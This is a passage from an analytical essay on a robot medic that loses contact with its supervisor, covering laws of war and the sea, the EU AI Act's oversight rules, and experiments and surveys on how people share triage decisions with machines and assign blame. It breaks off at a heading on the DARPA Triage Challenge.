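| Stop only for American casualties | A breach if the robot leaves enemy wounded without help it could have given |

The last row is relevant to Rensselaer's version of the scenario, in which the robot has a general duty to help wounded American soldiers. That wording may have been shorthand, but an army could not lawfully make it the robot's only instruction. If the robot finds a Marine with a stable fracture and an enemy soldier who is bleeding to death, it must help the enemy soldier first.

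Because the ban is on wilfully leaving people without care, an instruction given to a robot in advance can be stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a robot's failure in the moment. A commander who orders robots to pass by wounded enemies has deliberately chosen to leave them without care, whereas a programmer whose software mistakes a wounded soldier for a rock has not. The state may still have done too little to test that software.

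A wounded enemy may not be in a party's "power" when only a robot is beside him, since the robot cannot take him prisoner or keep others away. That could affect the duty of care, but the duty to search for and collect him applies either way. The rule on urgency gives no method for comparing one man who will probably die here with three patients who might deteriorate at the hospital. The Convention also does not specify whether a doctor, a medic or a machine must judge urgency.

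It also does not settle whether the robot may apply traction without approval. The words "without delay" count against waiting indefinitely for an answer, but a robot that gives treatment it is likely to get wrong may not be providing "adequate care". Article 45 requires provision even for unforeseen cases, and loss of contact is easy to foresee, so a commander who sends out a robot with no plan for it has done little to meet that requirement.

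### The duty to change course at sea

The Geneva duties apply in armed conflict. In peacetime, English law and the law of most US states impose no general duty on a passer-by to rescue a stranger. The law of the sea is much closer to the robot medic's situation, because it can require someone to abandon an unrelated journey and help.

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a ship's master who is in a position to help must go "with all speed" to people in distress, whatever their nationality or status, after learning of them from any source. A master who finds it impossible to go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. The duty can end when other ships are responding or the rescue service reports that help is no longer needed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires states to make masters help,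 as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers.

In the road case, this would mean that the robot stops for the Marine by default. A late delivery would not normally excuse driving past, but serious harm to the patients waiting for the medicine might. If another medic had already reached him, the robot could continue. If it drove past, it would have to record why, so that humans could review the decision.

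SOLAS also forbids a ship's owner, charterer or anyone else to stop the master from taking a decision that the master professionally judges necessary for safety of life at sea. A shipping company therefore cannot order its masters to ignore distress calls when cargo is late. The rule gives the master authority over a superior ashore on these decisions, which is roughly the reverse of telling a robot to defer to its operator. But the rule is based on trust in the master's professional judgement. A robot has no professional standing, so its designers could not invoke the same protection.

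The parallel is limited legally as well as geographically. The relevant chapter of SOLAS exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not bind even a navy's robot boat. The rescue duty also falls on the master personally, and under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, the owner is not liable if the master fails to help. If a ship has no identifiable master, that could leave no one responsible.

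### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees SOLAS, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its members agreed early on that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene. A person therefore still owes the duty to help, even if they work in a distant office.

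Drafts of the code treat contact loss mainly as a design problem. Designers define the conditions in which the ship can operate, called its operational envelope, and the fallback states it enters when it can't stay within them. A separate chapter covers search and rescue. The duty to assist remains, but a ship with nobody on board may be unable to pull someone from the water. It might still relay the distress call, stay close by or light the area for other rescuers.

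The SOLAS duty is hard to apply when the ship picks up a distress call on its short-range radio while its satellite link to the master is down. The duty begins when the master receives the information, so on a literal reading the master has no duty yet. A court might instead treat information that reaches the ship as information that reaches its master, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by buying a poor satellite link. The same problem arises when the robot medic has seen the Marine but the officer doesn't know about him.

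A fallback state can also conflict with rescue. Holding position may be the safest response to a broken link, but it doesn't help people drowning two kilometres away, so someone must decide whether a distress call overrides the fallback.

The first version of the IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary. The IMO's 2025 timetable scheduled this version for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory version to take effect on January 1, 2032. Even if the IMO keeps to that timetable, shipowners will have no binding international code for autonomous ships until 2032, though SOLAS continues to apply. The code would not cover robots on roads.

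### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that lets a civilian rescue robot rank casualties would very likely qualify. Some AI in medical devices and machinery is also high-risk under a separate provision.

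Article 14 requires designers to make high-risk systems open to effective human oversight while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

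This is close to having a human on the loop, though Article 14 does not require a human to approve each decision. An operator who has lost contact can still understand the robot's limits, but cannot notice a malfunction, reverse a decision or stop the robot. On a strict reading, nobody could use a high-risk robot medic where the link might fail. But Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which allows a looser reading. Under that reading, limits set before the mission, a physical stop button for people nearby and a short list of permitted treatments might be enough. The text doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

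Defining a "safe state" is another problem, because stopping isn't safe for a patient whose wound the robot is pressing on. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It leaves designers to decide what a safe failure means for someone who needs treatment.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That excludes the robot medic in the original scenario, even if a European army operated it. If the army lent the same robot to a civilian earthquake rescue, the exclusion would no longer hold for that use, and the high-risk rules could apply.

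The high-risk rules would not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, the National Law Review reported that month.

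Even when the rules apply, they may not cover a delivery robot that finds a casualty by chance, because the Act's list classifies systems by their intended purpose. A robot sold to carry parcels does not become a triage system when it comes across an injured person. But if the maker adds software that assesses injured people and decides which of them to help first, the robot may become high-risk and need testing, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements make sense for a machine that ranks casualties, but they also give a cautious manufacturer a reason to leave the software out and sell a robot that drives around the injured person.

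## Experiments in which people and machines share triage and rescue decisions

The EU's AI Act relies on human overseers to catch a triage system's mistakes. Several research groups have tested how people handle this kind of job by having them work with a computer program or robot in a simulated emergency. The link between person and machine worked throughout these experiments, but in one arrangement people told the machine their priorities beforehand and it then made every decision alone. This is close to the robot medic's situation when it is out of contact.

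### Three ways to share triage in a simulated pandemic

In February 2021, many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds for Covid-19 patients. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 volunteers from outside the medical field to play a doctor deciding who got a bed. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the volunteer sent each one to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds) or home. Patients could get worse or die while they waited. A card showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. The volunteers had a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for such a crisis and could follow their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer.

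Everyone did the first round alone. They then did three more in random order, each with a different arrangement:

- In the advice round, the program showed statistics about other patients and recommended a decision, but the volunteer made every choice.
- In the shared round, the volunteer and the program divided the patients. The program handed over patients whose scores were close together, and alerted the volunteer when it had no bed of the kind a patient needed.
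- In the advance-instruction round, the program triaged everyone by itself, using the guidelines and the priorities that the volunteer had given it earlier. The volunteer could only watch.

People followed the guidelines most often in the shared round, then in the advice round. The program working alone followed them less often than people did in either round, and not measurably more often than the volunteers had on their first attempt. More simulated patients also survived in the advice and shared rounds than when the program worked alone.

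Van den Bosch and colleagues don't report the size of these differences, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate. Each figure below is the average difference between a volunteer's two rounds, divided by how much that difference varied across volunteers. Researchers often call 0.8 large, although comparing people with themselves tends to give bigger numbers than comparing separate groups.

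| Advantage over the program working alone | Following the guidelines | Simulated patients surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| Shared work | 1.83 | 1.08 |

The volunteers liked the task least when the program worked alone, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. They also found this round less believable, with reported effect sizes of 0.41 compared with the advice round and 0.32 compared with the shared round, and they spent less effort weighing moral principles. But their ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the rounds, so the paper's claim that people could exercise more control in the advice and shared rounds depends more on their behavior than on those ratings.

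Feeling in control would be a poor guide anyway, because the volunteers generally reported having control even though only 54% of all decisions followed the guidelines. The shortage of beds made full compliance impossible, but some volunteers also told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing.

The advance-instruction round is most relevant to a robot medic that loses contact. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that advance instructions can preserve some control without a network connection, but their results led them to suggest that control exercised beforehand contributes little to meaningful human control.

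The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Each arrangement always used its own set of 16 patients, so if one set was slightly harder than the others, the difference would look like an effect of the arrangement. The program that gave advice also used different information from the one that worked alone. The survival figures come from a health model that the researchers designed to be plausible, without claiming it was medically valid.

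The instructions were also crude. Many volunteers seem to have kept an intensive care bed free for somebody sicker who might arrive later, even if that meant breaking the guidelines for the patient in front of them. The program had no rule for holding beds back, so it gave one to whoever qualified. Someone could have written such a rule beforehand, just as an officer could tell a robot medic with ten doses of a drug to keep two in reserve. The experiment is good evidence that these particular instructions did worse than a person who was present, and better instructions might have done worse too, but nobody tested any.

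### Turning a person's values into a score

Most of the same researchers had earlier tried the three arrangements with seven health professionals (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). Some came from hospitals, and some had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross. The researchers intended the advance-instruction arrangement partly for emergencies with unreliable communication, such as underground search and rescue.

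To instruct the program, each professional answered a questionnaire on whether a patient's age, profession, gender or family situation should affect who gets a scarce bed and, if so, which patients should come first. The program then scored every patient. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1, and each stated priority added or subtracted 0.25. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 or more meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

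Suppose a doctor answers that patients under 60, medical staff and parents should get priority. A severely ill librarian of 65 with no children scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward, even if intensive care has a free bed. A nurse of 40 with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. The doctor may have meant these answers only to break ties between equally sick patients, but in the formula they outweigh the difference in severity, so the healthier patient gets intensive care.

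The 2025 version changed the formula to add fitness to the patient's priority score, which could now be any value between −1 and +1, and raised the threshold for intensive care to 3. A severely ill patient with a priority score even slightly below zero therefore could not get an intensive care bed. How strong the person's preferences were hardly mattered for such a patient, because scores of −0.1 and −0.9 both sent the patient to the ward.

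Van den Bosch and colleagues also checked whether the volunteers' triage decisions matched the priorities they had stated. On a scale from −1 (always against them) to +1 (always in line with them), the volunteers averaged −0.02 when they worked alone. The program averaged −0.14 even though it had those priorities built into its formula, which suggests that the measure was weak or that the shortage of beds outweighed everything else. The researchers mainly blame the questionnaire, because it asked people what they valued in the abstract instead of having them decide cases.

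An officer who instructs a robot medic could make the same mistake. The officer can easily say whether a life should come before a delivery, but the answer is of little use. It would be safer to show the officer 20 cases with a wounded Marine and a late delivery, record what they choose, and then show them how the robot would act on the resulting instructions in 20 other cases.

The seven professionals were uncomfortable with the program that worked alone. Six ranked it last, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule it. Some thought it had followed their stated values, but none felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control. They also felt little responsibility for its decisions, even though they had helped write its rules. This is a problem for tracing, which requires someone who expects to answer for the machine. The study is weak evidence about professionals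 in general, because it had only seven participants and they always encountered this arrangement last, but designers shouldn't assume that a person who sets the priorities will feel answerable for the result.

### Delegating to a machine with the same priorities

People may not trust a machine with patients even if it follows their values. DARPA set up its In the Moment programme in 2022 partly to test this for military triage. Experienced medics disagree about hard cases, so developers can't mark an algorithm's decisions against a list of right answers. The plan was to study how trusted professionals decide and tune algorithms to decide in similar ways. Other professionals would then see decisions made by people, tuned algorithms and untuned algorithms, without knowing which was which, and choose which decision-makers they would delegate to.

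This design usefully hides the source of each decision, which separates what professionals think of the decisions from what they think of machines. But someone can prefer an algorithm because it shares their mistakes. If a medic tends to underrate internal bleeding in patients who are sitting up, an algorithm with the same tendency will look sensible to that medic without making those patients any safer.

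Choosing an algorithm from a record of its decisions is also easier than standing by while it sends a patient home, which the Dutch professionals disliked. A professional who declines to delegate can normally do the triage personally, but at the roadside with no contact, refusing to delegate leaves the Marine with the robot's fallback behaviour. A medic might reasonably reject an algorithm when able to do the triage personally and want it switched on when out of contact, so a study of delegation should ask about both situations.

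### A firefighting robot that passes on the hard decisions

A machine can also keep the less morally sensitive decisions and pass the rest to a person. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested this with 72 people in a simulated burning office building. They based the task on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its firefighting robot. Each participant and a robot had up to 15 minutes to find and rescue the victims. They had to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone and whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim.

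The robot needed a way to tell which decisions were sensitive. The researchers asked 54 people to rate situations, then fitted equations to the answers to produce a score from 0 to 6. For example, suppose that the building is hotter than the safety limit and a critically injured victim is a long way from the source of the fire. The sensitivity of deciding whether to send in firefighters is then

6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse).

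Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The cautious version referred every decision that scored above 3.5 to the participant, and the independent version referred only those above 5.0. With 60 minutes left, the rescue decision scores 3.47, so both versions decide for themselves. With 30 minutes left it scores 4.97, so only the cautious version refers it. One minute later it scores 5.02, and both refer it. Participants could also take a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

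Overall, the cautious robot gave people 71% of the decisions and the independent one 19%. Participants rated the cautious robot as more moral (5.81 out of 7, against 5.44) but not as significantly more competent. They also overrode its division of the work less often, which was the largest effect in the study (0.63).

Verhagen and colleagues measured control with five components, including the participant's knowledge of the situation, understanding of the robot and sense of responsibility. The weakest component set the final score, so a participant who felt responsible but didn't understand the robot would still score badly. The average was 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the independent one, a small but statistically significant difference. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the robots differed in how much they passed on. Of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot and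 11 the independent one.

The extra control made little difference to the proportion of victims rescued, and most participants rescued everyone. Verhagen and colleagues had deliberately made the task achievable, which left little room for improvement. A harder task might have revealed a benefit, or might have shown that people became overloaded when the cautious robot kept asking.

The researchers also varied what the robot told people when it divided the work. All participants got a basic account of the situation and its sensitivity score. One group got nothing more, another saw how much each factor had contributed to the score, and a third saw the likely good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took decisions back more often, especially highly sensitive ones that the independent robot had kept. Several of them said that they felt responsible or that a machine shouldn't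 make such a decision.

Explaining consequences seems to prompt people to step in, although the overall link between the type of explanation and people's behaviour was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). Explaining consequences didn't change people's trust in the robot or their control score. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, but a robot medic would have to predict them from what it could see of the leg. A wrong prediction could prompt a doctor to take over for a bad reason.

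When a robot that passes hard decisions to humans loses contact, it has to make those decisions itself, even though its designers thought it shouldn't. The cautious robot would have to make the 71% of decisions that it used to pass on, compared with 19% for the independent one. If its designers had tested it only on the decisions it normally keeps, they would know very little about how it handles the rest. So a robot that defers a lot while it is connected needs more testing for contact loss.

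### Does a human monitor catch the machine's mistakes?

Much of the case for keeping a human on the loop assumes that the human will notice when the machine goes wrong, and the firefighting experiment gives one reason to doubt this. In the survey behind the sensitivity scores, people became uncomfortable with a machine making decisions that scored above about 4.2. The independent robot kept decisions scoring up to 5.0 for itself, so participants had good reason to take back those in between. They did so only 27% of the time, even though they were allowed to intervene and had no other job to do. The robot wasn't necessarily wrong in these cases.

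Monitoring is hard both because it is boring and because a supervisor can have too much to do. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* that an overloaded supervisor may lose track of the situation. When a supervisor misses a moral decision, the machine makes it by default.

*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested for errors more directly. Participants did triage in a simulated pandemic with either a biased or an unbiased program, which only gave advice. In neither case did the advice come with explanations. Participants with the biased program did not correct for its bias, so the team's decisions were biased too. An advice-only program was one of the two arrangements that did well in the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues,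 and most of the Dutch professionals ranked it first. But in the Radboud experiment, having a person make every decision did not provide the protection that people expect from it.

The interviews with those professionals suggest how this happens. When the program's advice differed from their own opinion, many took that as a sign to change their minds, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, van der Waa and colleagues had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts, who had assigned care to the same patients with no limit on beds. The program offered explanations that might have made the professionals more critical, but they rarely read them because they felt too rushed. One said of the program that worked alone, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

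Bad advice can also introduce a bias that people would not otherwise show. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts read about mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the group that got no advice treated people of different races and religions alike. But when a biased algorithm gave advice, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

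The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the same biased system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. This seems the most useful finding for designers of a robot medic, because they can choose what it tells the doctor. "Thigh swollen, pulse weak, no open wound" leaves the doctor more room to disagree than "Traction recommended." The doctor still depends on the robot to measure the pulse correctly, however the report is worded.

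Doctors who work quickly also follow advice. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records. Each physician then saw an estimate from one of two AI systems, only one of which provided explanations. LISAvienna, a life sciences organisation in Vienna, reported that the AI shifted the physicians' estimates by about 30% on average. Physicians should move towards an estimate that is better than theirs, but a physician who moves that far can't also serve as an independent check on the system.

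People may be no better at resisting bad advice from each other than from machines. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human colleague. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. Replacing the robot's recommendation with a junior medic's would therefore not remove the problem. Over-reliance on machines may partly be a general habit of agreeing with whoever answers first.

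In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ordinary people decided how urgently a medical problem needed care, with help from either a symptom-checking app or ChatGPT. They often ignored incorrect recommendations, particularly those from ChatGPT. People with a good app decided more accurately than they did alone but less accurately than the app itself, so they may have ignored some of its correct recommendations too.

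Human decisions may also need correcting. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* included a triage question whose correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. At first, only 12% of the physicians answered correctly, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Many of the improvements after the physicians received AI assistance came on this question. Physicians taught to distrust every recommendation would not have made those improvements.

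In most of these experiments, people moved partway towards the advice they received. This helps when the advice is better than their own judgement and does harm when it is worse, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Someone monitoring advice that is usually correct may also have little reason to check it, and may be least alert when a rare error occurs.

Over-reliance also shortens how long a robot medic should wait for a doctor. In the earlier waiting model, the robot chose the right treatment 80% of the time and the doctor 95%, and it was worth waiting if outages averaged less than 3.75 minutes. That assumed the doctor would judge the leg independently. If a busy doctor instead simply approves the robot's recommendation in half of all cases, the doctor's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%, and the limit on average outage length halves to just under two minutes.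 If the doctor approves everything, waiting has no medical benefit and the Marine bleeds for longer.

Designers could have the robot send its observations first and hold back its recommendation until the doctor has given an opinion. The doctor would need more time to form an opinion than to approve a suggestion, and a poor connection might drop before the answer came. For a decision that can't be undone, such as giving morphine, the extra minute is probably worth it.

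## Surveys of what people want a robot to do and whom they blame

The volunteers in those experiments made triage decisions or watched a machine make them. In a vignette study, people instead read a short story about a decision, then rate how acceptable it was or how much blame each character deserves. Researchers write versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the rescuer is a human or a robot, and give each reader one at random. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, that detail probably caused the difference.

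Written scenarios let researchers ask about robots that don't exist and deadly situations they couldn't stage. But respondents are reacting to a few paragraphs with nothing at stake, and small changes in wording can change their answers.

### One fisherman or two drunk boaters

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) uses a story in which two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water, and the fisherman drifts away from the other two. A lifeguard, either a human or a robot, must save either the fisherman or the two people who caused the crash, because there isn't time to save all three.

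In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults, recruited through student mailing lists, rated the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. When the lifeguard was human, saving the fisherman scored 0.31 points higher than saving the pair, a difference that could be due to chance. When the lifeguard was a robot, the difference was 1.01 points. They accepted either choice from a human but wanted the robot to save the innocent fisherman, even though one more person would drown.

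About 19,000 people then answered questions about the robot on the website of Finland's public broadcaster. They gave saving the fisherman an average of 6.32 out of 7 for acceptability, and saving the drunk pair 2.94. In a second version, a motor failure caused the crash and nobody was to blame. The scores were then 4.93 for saving one person and 5.10 for saving two, so the number of lives made very little difference. (Anyone could take part, everyone saw the drunk version first, and there was no human lifeguard for comparison.)

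Later experiments changed who was drunk, which separated the effect of blame from the effect of numbers. The table shows how many points less acceptable, on the seven-point scale, readers found a choice when an android made it than when a human did. Most of the English-speaking participants lived in the UK.

| The lifeguard's choice | English-speaking sample | Czech sample |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one drunk person, leaves two sober ones | 0.69 | 0.76 |
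| Saves two drunk people, leaves one sober one | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Saves one, leaves two, all equally to blame or equally innocent | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Saves two, leaves one, all equally to blame or equally innocent | 0.05 (not significant) | Not tested |

The approval gap between the android and a human was largest when the android made a choice that readers already disliked. Averaged over all the choices and experiments, readers rated a robot's decision 0.17 standard deviations lower than a human's, which is a small difference. With a gap of that size, roughly 57% of the people who read about a robot would rate its decision below the average for a human, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

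Readers' judgments also depended on how the story described the robot. They judged an android more harshly than a human for saving the drunk pair, whether or not the story said it could think for itself like a human. They judged a floating drone more harshly than a human only if it had that ability. Readers might therefore judge a robot medic that looks like a cart on wheels less harshly than the androids in the table.

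The readers' preference for saving the fisherman does not make it the right policy. Over 100 such accidents, a robot that followed this preference would save 100 people, while one that always went to the larger group would save 200. The First Geneva Convention also bars a military robot from adopting the preference as a rule for treating casualties, because it requires the order of treatment to be based on medical urgency. When a drunk driver and another soldier are hurt in a crash, the driver must be treated first if he is closer to death. Sundvall and colleagues did not ask readers to weigh innocence against medical urgency, and many might agree with the Convention if asked.

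### When the robot does nothing

People's views on inaction matter more for the robot medic than for the lifeguard, because the medic can drive past the Marine or stand beside him waiting for an answer. Most of the evidence comes from versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. In two experiments with 316 people, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015) found that people expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

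Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found further evidence in three studies that people blame robots more for inaction. According to Sundvall and colleagues, this pattern held only for robots that didn't look human, while participants treated humanoid robots much as they treated people. Sundvall and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act. They suggest this is because people who see a robot stand idle may wonder why anyone gave it the job.

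So an army shouldn't expect to avoid criticism by programming its robot medics to stop and wait when the link fails. But the comparison is loose, because the robot in a trolley problem has to cause a death to save the others, while the medic could help the Marine without killing anybody. The trolley robot also isn't waiting for permission. People might well forgive a robot that was still trying to call a doctor, or they might be angrier with it because it knew the Marine needed one.

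### Orders to medicate by force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) tested a case in which following a human's instructions means overriding a patient. In a story set in 2035, a supervising doctor has told a nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure a patient takes some medicine, but the patient refuses. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor.

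In the first experiment, 135 people recruited at a Finnish public library rated the robot about one point lower than the human on a seven-point scale for forcing the medicine on the patient, but rated the two about equally for disobeying. Three more experiments, with 981, 267 and 500 people, found the same lower rating for a robot that used force. The difference remained whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI.

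One result fits poorly with the idea that people want unreliable machines to defer. Readers switched to preferring obedience when the human nurse was incompetent, but not when the robot was.

However, the robot in this story disobeys by leaving the patient alone, whereas a robot medic that applies traction without approval acts on the patient's body. The experiments don't show that people would approve of that. They are more relevant if the Marine is conscious and refuses traction while a doctor on the radio insists on it. Readers would probably side with a robot that respected his refusal, although a Marine who may bleed to death is a harder case than a patient who could do without the medicine.

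An informal reader poll by Robohub asked whether a care robot should bring alcohol to a patient with an addiction, against the doctor's orders. If the patient didn't own the robot, people leaned towards following the doctor. Almost half of those who had said that a robot should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when the patient wasn't the owner. The poll is weak evidence. It seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two are compatible if people mainly want the robot to hold back, both from forcing medicine on someone and from bringing them a harmful drink.

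Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who could plausibly have a robot nurse one day. Most reacted with fear or aversion to the version in which the robot uses force, chiefly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Many became so absorbed in the loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human would be worse, since a human would know what they were doing. Others said that a human could at least explain the decision, and a 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant, which neither a human nor a robot can do when contact is lost.

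Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible. Many were unsure who should ultimately be held responsible, but were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

Protecting patients from force may not be the only reason people judge robots more harshly. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* reports on a later study, also led by Laakasuo, of decisions about end-of-life care for people in a coma, who can't object. Participants in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain were less accepting of these decisions when AI or robots made them than when human doctors did.

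The rescue and nursing experiments drew on students, library visitors, volunteers and paid online participants. Neither team specifically recruited soldiers or medics, who may be more used to following orders and to treating people who object. The care-home residents come closest to a sample of patients, but their concern was long-term care, which is very different from treating someone injured on a road.

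Approval also depends partly on luck. In one of the nursing experiments, some readers learned that the patient died the next day of a sudden illness. They rated the nurse's decision lower than other readers did, although the nurse made the same choice with the same information. Some may have assumed that the decision caused the death, but the story didn't say so. A commander who kept or scrapped a policy for robot medics based on the outcry after one death would make a similar mistake.

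### A doctor who cannot be reached

These stories resemble the robot medic's problem but don't quite test it, because the lifeguard has no orders and consults nobody, while the nurse's doctor has already decided. To find out how losing contact changes people's judgement, researchers would have to vary only whether the supervisor can be reached.

Malle's morphine case could be adapted to test whether people judge a robot differently when no human can be reached. The doctor could be reached in half the versions, and nobody would answer in the other half. In each half, the robot would either give the extra dose without approval or wait. If respondents disapproved of the dose equally in both halves, they would be objecting to robots giving morphine on their own authority at all. If they disapproved much less when nobody answered, they would be treating the duty to ask as no longer binding when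 asking is impossible. Adding versions with a human nurse in the robot's place would show whether either reaction was specific to robots.

Sundvall and colleagues calculated that one of their later experiments needed about 235 people per group to detect a modest difference reliably. At that size, the eight versions in this study would need around 1,880 people in total, which would be cheap compared with a field trial. The story should also state the risk of an overdose, because participants who think of morphine only as pain relief would be judging a different decision.

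### Who gets the blame for a fatal triage error

Two experiments in a 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, tested how blame depends on the human's role. Participants read a story in which a hospital's AI triage system misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. They rated how responsible four parties were: the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

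In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. The system's rating was effectively the same in all three versions. The nurse's ratings in and on the loop were very similar, but both differed from the out-of-the-loop rating by at least 1.39 standard deviations, a gap that puts about 92% of one group beyond the other group's average. For the IT staff and the board, the gap was at least 0.73 standard deviations. The abstract doesn't give the direction of these gaps, but presumably people blamed the nurse less when the nurse had no part in the decision.

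Lawyers and engineers put a lot of weight on the difference between approving a decision and supervising a machine that makes it, but these readers hardly distinguished between the two. Someone watching 20 robots could therefore be blamed as much for a mistake as someone who had studied the case and approved the decision. An operator whose link has failed is in an even worse position if people still see them as supervising. The experiment didn't include a failed link, so it is unclear whether readers would make allowances for one.

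The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing. When it didn't, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible. This effect explains about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, which most researchers would call small, though it is described as pronounced in the abstract. Ratings for the nurse and the system didn't measurably change.

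A hospital or army that meets both conditions may therefore reduce the blame on its leaders and designers but not on the person operating the robot. This looks like the "moral crumple zone" that Longo warns about. Operators would need some other protection, such as a log showing that the link was down when the robot decided.

The ratings also don't settle the argument about responsibility gaps, because people often blame someone unfairly. They are better used to predict who will face complaints when a machine makes a fatal mistake.

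What a robot says afterwards can also change people's reactions. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments, with 3,596 people, about robots that had to break one norm to follow another. A justification, which identifies the norm or value the action served, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than a plain explanation did. It worked even on people who thought the robot had done the wrong thing. For example, a robot medic could explain that it left the Marine because five minutes had passed without an answer, or justify leaving him by saying that patients at the hospital would have died without the medicine.

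That is a good reason to have robots record the priorities behind their decisions. But a robot that had misread the leg could give the same justification, and it might be just as persuasive. Anyone reviewing the case should look at the sensor records and the state of the communications link before reading the robot's reasons.

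## Field trials of machines that assess casualties

The robot medic's decision about the Marine, any justification it gives afterwards, and how long it should wait for a doctor all depend on how well it has assessed his leg. Several groups have tested how well machines judge injuries in staged emergencies, and the largest of these trials ended in November 2026.

The robot medic needs three separate abilities:

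- **Assessing** a casualty means finding out what is wrong and how urgent it is.
- **Treating** a casualty means doing something about it, such as pressing on a wound or applying traction.
- **Weighing** a casualty against the mission means deciding whether the injury matters more than the delivery.

A robot could be excellent at one of these and useless at the others. The trials mostly test assessment.

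Assessment covers severe bleeding, trouble breathing, heart rate, breathing rate, wounds and alertness. A human medic checks many of these by touch, but a robot usually has to work from a distance, sometimes in smoke or darkness. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes how one team's robots do this. One camera estimates heart rate from tiny changes in the colour of the face and a 3D camera tracks the chest as it rises and falls, but neither can detect blood collecting inside a thigh.

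### The DARPA Triage Challenge

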